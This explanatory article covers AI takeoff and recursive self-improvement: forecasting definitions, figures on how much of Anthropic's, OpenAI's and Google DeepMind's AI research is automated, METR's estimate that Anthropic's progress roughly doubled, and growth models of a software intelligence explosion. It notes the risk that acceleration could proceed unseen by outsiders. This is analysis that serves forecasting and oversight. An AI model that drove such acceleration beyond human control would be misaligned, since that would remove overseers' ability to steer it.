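# AI takeoff: how AI-automated AI research could compound, and what that means for human control

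## What takeoff means

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI systems contribute so much to AI research that progress in AI itself speeds up. If it runs its course, it ends with systems far more capable than humans. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which better AI systems help build still better ones. Forecasters disagree about whether the loop is strong enough to produce a takeoff and how long a takeoff would last, with estimates of its length ranging from minutes to centuries.

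AI takeoff was a speculative subject for decades. It is less speculative now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports. People disagree about what this means. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers see AI-assisted research as the first stage of a self-improvement loop, while others think it is about as momentous as the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Part of this is a real disagreement about the world, and part comes from people using the same few phrases to mean different things.

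### How developers improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies that build these models improve them through a process close to ordinary experimental science. A researcher proposes a change, such as a new training method or a different mix of data. Someone writes the code, runs a small experiment and checks whether the result is real or caused by a bug. Changes that hold up go into a large training run, which can take three months or more. Then the staff evaluate the new model and start again.

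Toner and colleagues divide this work between the two main jobs at a frontier developer. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers implement the experiments, keep them from crashing, find efficiency gains, and build the datasets and simulated environments in which models learn.

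Economists describe the same process by its inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts labour, data and computing power ("compute") as inputs, and divides compute by use. Training compute is used to train the final model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas. Inference compute is used to run existing models, including any that do research, so it supplies AI labour. The paper cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to training that never directly shaped a public product. If a company's research staff doubled overnight, twice as many people would want to run experiments on the same chips.

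Apart from larger models, the main product of this work is better software. Cunningham and colleagues measure it as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

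### From Good's machine to Christiano's doublings

The founding argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Parts of the paper still seem current, such as Good's view that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In its best-known line, which Scribner (2026) quotes in the Axios article *What "RSI" means*, Good calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell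 them how to keep it under control.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Its origin is unclear, but Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it and perhaps coining it. Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes an AI that becomes smarter at many tasks, including writing the functions that make up an AI's mind, and can therefore rewrite its own. The chapter argues that past rates of progress are a poor guide, because humans have accumulated knowledge and tools for millennia without ever redesigning their brains. A blog post from December of that year, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, goes further, arguing that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or shoot upward ("FOOM", in the slang of the debate) when applied to itself, and that anything resembling the pace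 of human progress would be very unlikely. This argument depends heavily on improvements not becoming harder to make. If each gain makes the next one harder by roughly the right amount, growth can look ordinary.

The "self" in "self-improvement" can mislead, because today's version is mostly a company using existing models to do some of the work of training a new, separate model. Much of the early literature pictured a single program editing its own code. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys software of that kind and the computational limits on it.

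In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long machines take to go from human level to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, lists the categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, adds a milestone called the crossover, after which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort going into improving the system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). The crossover matters because after it, optimization power grows as the system becomes more capable.

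In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by progress in the machine itself. Under his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.) Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. At growth of 3% a year, roughly the recent norm, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, six times the norm and far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and a one-year doubling would follow. On Bostrom's scale, a transition lasting a few years would be moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then working on AI strategy at Oxford, used a third scale, on which fast takeoffs last months or less and slow ones last years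 or decades. Readers can therefore learn little from a forecast of a "slow takeoff" without knowing which definition it uses.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of any powerful AI is easier to build, so it would arrive first and already have almost as large an effect. The world would then be in upheaval before superintelligence appeared. Yudkowsky disputed this in a long exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but far less than 10% of the effect on the world, so a near-miss at general intelligence may be worth very little. Christiano's essay had anticipated this example, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select their systems for it.

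Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure, because regulation and slow adoption limit how much a clever system can raise GDP. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if design wasn't what delayed vaccines. He expected output to grow about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

The complaint about the measure has merit regardless of who is right about chimpanzees. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an essay on the same definition, points out that AI could improve gradually and still barely affect economic output until very late. For example, suppose AI makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows at 3%. In the first year AI adds one percentage point to growth, which a statistician could miss, but in the seventh year it adds about 35 points.

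Many people also misread "slow" as "a long way off". Christiano meant a smooth takeoff, which might well be over sooner in calendar time, as another essay points out in its title, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. The date at which takeoff starts and the speed at which it proceeds are separate quantities. A takeoff could begin in 2027 and last fifteen years, or begin in 2045 and last six months. The two may be linked, since more chips would already be installed at a later start. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy separates them by defining speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

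Takeoff speed also affects which preparations are worthwhile. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute, explains that someone who expects a very fast takeoff should concentrate on getting the technical details right beforehand. Someone who expects a slower one has more reason to build the capacity to steer governments and companies while it happens.

### Four claims that people run together

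Someone who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun could be making any of four claims, and they differ enormously in strength.

| Claim | What has to be true | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps with AI research | Today's systems are one input to building tomorrow's | Whether progress speeds up by 1% or tenfold |
| Full automation of AI research | No step needs a human any longer | Whether improvements get harder faster than the AI gets better |
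| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips | How steep the acceleration is and how long it lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | Years of progress fit into months or less (Chan and colleagues), or capabilities reach infinity in finite time (Cunningham and colleagues) | Where progress would level off in reality |

The claim in the top row is almost trivially true. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies feed back into their own improvement in some way, and that AI has done so for a long time. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, which is a weak feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" even when humans do nearly all the work, and even when the gains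 soon fizzle out. Others keep the term for full automation. Scribner defines it as an AI model building better versions of itself without human guidance. So people can agree on the facts about current AI research and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started.

Full automation is different from automatability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI being able to make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies could reach that point and still employ researchers for years, because new tools spread slowly or because the law requires people in the process.

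Full automation of AI design does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although Good claimed that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Suppose each generation of AI designs the next with no human help. The first makes its successor twice as good, the second makes its successor 50% better, the third 25% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good assumed, but quality never reaches five times its starting level.

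The general version of the point uses elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. For an output *Y* and an input *X*, it is the slope of log *Y* against log *X*. If *Y* = *X*^*a*, the elasticity is *a*, so with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.4.

Cunningham and colleagues show that, with outside inputs fixed, software progress accelerates only if making software 1% better raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by more than 1%. This means the elasticity of that rate with respect to the level of software must be above 1. If it is exactly 1, software grows at a steady percentage rate, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves.

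Without AI in the loop, the figure is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has taken more and more research effort. AI adds a second path, in which better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. Full automation can make that path much stronger, but it does not by definition bring the total above 1. Researchers usually write the test for a fully automated field as *r* > 1, where *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop can also run short of something AI does not supply, such as chips for experiments.

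Self-sustaining acceleration also doesn't require full automation. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, the number of human researchers stays fixed, and progress still accelerates if the feedback loop through AI is strong enough. The acceleration can also stop if AI is good at speeding up only one part of the process, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already achieves half of what the hardware allows, its speed can double only once. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

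The two senses of "intelligence explosion" can also classify the same case differently. If progress ran at ten times its normal pace for two years and then faded, a year's advances would arrive about every five weeks during that period. This would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but it would not meet the stricter definition of Cunningham and colleagues at all. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also identifies growth that eventually outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite at any date. Its author doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and researchers generally expect the equation to stop matching reality before that point.

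### Software and hardware routes

Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better chips as part of AI research, insofar as this improves AI. AI can speed up its own development by improving the software that runs on existing chips, helping to design better chips, or helping to produce more of them. Chan and colleagues define software broadly, to include data, algorithms, code, and even the way a company manages its research.

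Most recent work focuses on software, mainly because software improvements feed back into research faster than hardware improvements do. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately. A better chip design has to be manufactured, and extra production may need a new factory, so those feedback loops take years. Chan and colleagues also point to AI systems' rapid improvement at the work that produces software advances. Training a new model may still take months, but developers can also keep upgrading a model they have already trained.

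Hardware itself is growing quickly. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the total number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. But better AI is slow to lead to still more chips. Often it does so through revenue. More capable models bring in more money, which pays for more compute, which makes the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already within single companies. They mostly leave the wider economic loops out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because those loops are slower.

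Some routes would also be easier for outsiders to detect than others. New chip factories are hard to hide, but a takeoff through software alone needs no new buildings. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world.

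## How much AI research is already automated

A software takeoff could happen without outsiders seeing it, so most of what they know about one comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, all published figures on their own research between June and October 2026. AI writes most of the production code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's AI agents log more working hours than its researchers do. People still choose what to work on. The effect on the pace of progress is much harder to measure. The only detailed outside assessment covers just Anthropic and estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

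### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write, edit and run code by itself. The amount of code merged per engineer each day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

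Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new Claude model, as without AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such an estimate.

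Anthropic also tests each new Claude model's skill by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking for a version that runs as fast as possible and still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so these results don't mean that Anthropic's real training runs are 52 times faster. But the models have clearly passed skilled humans at this kind of work, in which someone else sets the goal and a computer can check the answer.

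Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks also rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged success. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and within about two hours Claude had traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

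The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how closely people supervise the work. In September 2026, Anthropic put the share of work that Claude did with only high-level supervision at 26% in August, up from 1% in March. This share can be far below the 80% figure because Claude can write an entire program while an engineer redirects it every few minutes.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal, though Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was judging by its own metrics. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

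Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less than one. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, which would come to about $150,000 over a working year. A tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day.

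These numbers show that agents are now a large input to OpenAI's research, but they don't measure what the agents produce. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug, so 3.1 agent-workdays are not the same as 3.1 extra researchers. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too, so it is hard to know how much of the increase is due to agents.

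OpenAI also tried to measure whether the agents succeed, using an AI classifier to sort tasks by how long a human would need and to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Perhaps the most convincing sign that agents save people time is one that doesn't rely on people estimating their own productivity. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

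By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was also writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capabilities had climbed steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

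But weeks later, in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He was using the term loosely to mean AI helping to build its successors. Both statements could be true if the change was very recent, or if AI was doing a lot of the work but the lab was only keeping to its old trend, since steady progress tends to need more and more research effort.

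### From code to progress

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's code, yet the company's progress has been steady. This is less surprising given that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%. The slowdown finding is out of date, because the trial used tools from early 2025 and today's are far better. The misjudgement still matters for any survey of staff, and Anthropic cites METR's research as one reason to discount the median of 4 in its own survey.

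METR started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber (METR, 2026). If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not time tasks reliably when a developer had several agents running at once. Randomised trials are the best available check on self-reports, and these problems made them much harder to run as AI tools became more useful.

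As a result, surveys carry more weight than they should. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

People who know exactly how much faster they work with AI may still misjudge how much more they achieve. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work. A survey of AI users by METR (2026) therefore separated speed uplift,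 the difference in how long tasks take, from value uplift, which depends on what the respondent, their team or their managers would find valuable. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, applies similar reasoning to code. Its author guessed that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers' productivity rises less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value.

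The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much it can raise a researcher's output. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, with 20 spent on coding and 20 on everything else, such as choosing the experiment, interpreting the results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the whole project takes 22.5, so the researcher finishes about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, each project would still take 20 hours, so faster coding alone can at most double the researcher's output.

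More generally, if coding takes up a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

which can never exceed 1 / (1 − *s*). If coding were 80% of the work, the limit would be 5 instead of 2. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Its engineers now push so much code around the organisation that human review has become a bottleneck. The company has added an automated reviewer, which would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. This helps, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

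The 40-hour example cannot fully describe Anthropic, though. A researcher who finishes twice as many projects, each with the same amount of code as before, writes only twice as much code. To write eight times as much, either coding would have to have been at least seven-eighths of the original work, or each project would have to use more code than before. The second seems likely, because when code takes little time to write, people can build quick tests of ideas they would once have debated or dropped.

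METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) asked how large the uplift must be if people substitute code for other work in this way. He assumed that each line was as good as pre-2025 code and tried several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2. The elasticity from the previous section helps explain this result. If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to code, eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

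Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree. Kwa's view depends heavily on the assumption about the code. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as a human's, after being worse in late 2025, but well-written code can still be part of a program that hardly matters. One possibility raised in the online discussion of Kwa's note is that a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

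Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how strong a claim Anthropic's median of 4 would be if taken literally. Anthropic would be equally well off with no AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. The post describes an uplift of this size as very unlikely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

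Another approach is to look at how quickly the models improve instead of how productive their builders are. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and a computer can grade the result.

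METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and did not ask to test the unreleased models. For the unreleased models, METR used the date when most employees got access. That date is useful because a model can speed up research inside a company well before its public release, and some models are never released.

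Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the pace. The unreleased internal models make this explanation much harder to defend.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

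The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as about how task difficulty is distributed, put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

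METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on other evidence, and the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence because, according to METR, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since competitors would value a list of what speeds up research at a leading company, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. The team was not unanimous about the conclusion.

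The figure also covers only part of what an AI researcher does. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) mention METR's own caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) shares this reservation but still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, since much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, although a company that improved only at those would eventually run into the limit from Amdahl's law.

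METR then asked how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If both figures are right, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

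Anthropic had made a similar estimate itself. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to Chan and Huamani, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

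The difference between "not yet 2" and 1.97 matters because Anthropic has tied its safety commitments to such numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks that it already has. Estimates from the public data range from 1.1 to 2.9,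 so they can't settle whether the company is above or below 2.

### Twice the progress, ten times the labour

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, estimating in informal Slack polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is reasonable because people answered the polls with emoji. The estimates of 12 and 2 do not necessarily conflict, because the 12 refers to researchers' labour and the 2 to the resulting models.

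Cotra infers the speed-up in software progress from the speed-up in overall capabilities progress. If training compute and better software used to contribute equally to a model's capabilities, each added one unit of progress a year. For the total to rise from two units a year to four while compute still adds one, software must add three, triple its earlier rate. After allowing for different assumptions and for other causes of some of the speed-up, Cotra settles on a speed-up of two to three times.

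In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour increases, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done to make progress two to three times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10.

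This is a good reason not to dismiss the 12 just because progress has only doubled, but it isn't independent evidence that the uplift is 10. The calculation starts from METR's estimate of progress, inherits its uncertainty, and assumes that AI is the main cause of the speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has risen by only 1.1 or 1.4 times, the same reasoning gives a much smaller number. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about experimental compute. If labour counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, tripling software progress would take about 5 times the labour instead of 9.

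METR's estimate surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Before the assessment, a sceptic could reasonably say that the companies' figures all measured activity. That is now harder to say of Anthropic's figures, but it is still fair for most of those OpenAI has published.

### What people still decide

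The main thing left to humans is research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic also counts knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end as part of research taste. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI sorted the tokens (small chunks of text) that its agents produced by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on through building and running experiments to communicating the results. All categories grew between January and August 2026. Writing code was the largest in January, and help with technical problems and the monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. This is consistent with people making the big decisions, but planning would be a small share of tokens even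 if agents did all of it, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence and coding it takes thousands of lines.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that the session later had to recover from. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

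The 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when the human had gone astray. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Taking both figures at face value, Claude would beat the researchers overall only if they went astray more than two-thirds of the time, and they presumably do better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is more interesting, because it compares models on the same moments.

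Choosing the next step in a session is also much easier than choosing the problem. In an Anthropic study of how weaker models can supervise stronger ones, Claude agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the question and decided how to score the answers. METR likewise concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

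People disagree about how much the need for research taste, the ability to choose the right problems, limits full automation. If research success depends mostly on taste, then AI that does everything else is still only a very good assistant. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. The company also suspects that taste may be another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire.

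Experiments that are quick to implement can partly make up for poor research taste. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. A team that can test twenty ideas needs less skill at guessing which one will work. But this only works while the tests are small, and someone still has to choose well before a large training run starts. Anthropic's staff say their models have already produced more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

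## How AI progress could feed on itself

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research, while people still make the main decisions. If AI took over those decisions too, a company could run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed. Each software improvement would let the same chips run more researchers, or better ones, and those researchers would improve the software again. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress would keep speeding up only if the AI workforce grew fast enough to make up for this.

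Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and produces one "paper", or unit of progress, a month. After two papers, an AI researcher needs only half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two. The next doubling takes more papers, and the outcome depends on how many more.

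| Doubling of efficiency | Researchers at work | If the papers needed triple each time | If the papers needed rise by half each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, about 1.1 months |

Improvements get harder in both cases. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, it takes 50% longer, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, it takes 25% less time, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line between the two is exactly twice as many papers. So a takeoff is possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly.

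### Millions of researchers on the same chips

The toy model starts with one researcher, but a real company would start with far more. Chan and colleagues estimate the number by dividing the tokens a developer's chips can produce in a day by the tokens a researcher's day of work takes. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. These figures give 20 million researchers. They allow for the tokens per researcher-day being about ten times higher or lower, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

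Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on its chips and the number of messages ChatGPT sends. It then estimated how many tokens equal a human working day in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But on software tasks of known length, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a person's day of work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000 digital workers.

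All of these figures describe how many workers the chips could run if AI could do everything a researcher does, which today's AI can't. Chan and colleagues assume that a system as good as an expert would need about as much compute to run as current models, but it might need far more at first. Forethought gives the example of a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The estimate also devotes all of OpenAI's inference compute to research, although much of it currently serves customers. Even if Chan and colleagues' central figure were a thousand times too high, though, the AI workforce would still be larger than the total staff of the frontier labs, which Epoch AI puts at only about 10,000 people, many of whom aren't researchers.

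A large workforce speeds up progress, but progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce keeps growing. A fixed workforce of twenty million researchers would use up the easy ideas and then slow down. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the current pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce running on the same chips would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

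### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation in general, and which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is software quality, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *E* is the amount of research labour, human or AI. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, *λ* is lower than 1. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out compute and data, either of which could hold progress back.

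Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of software, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

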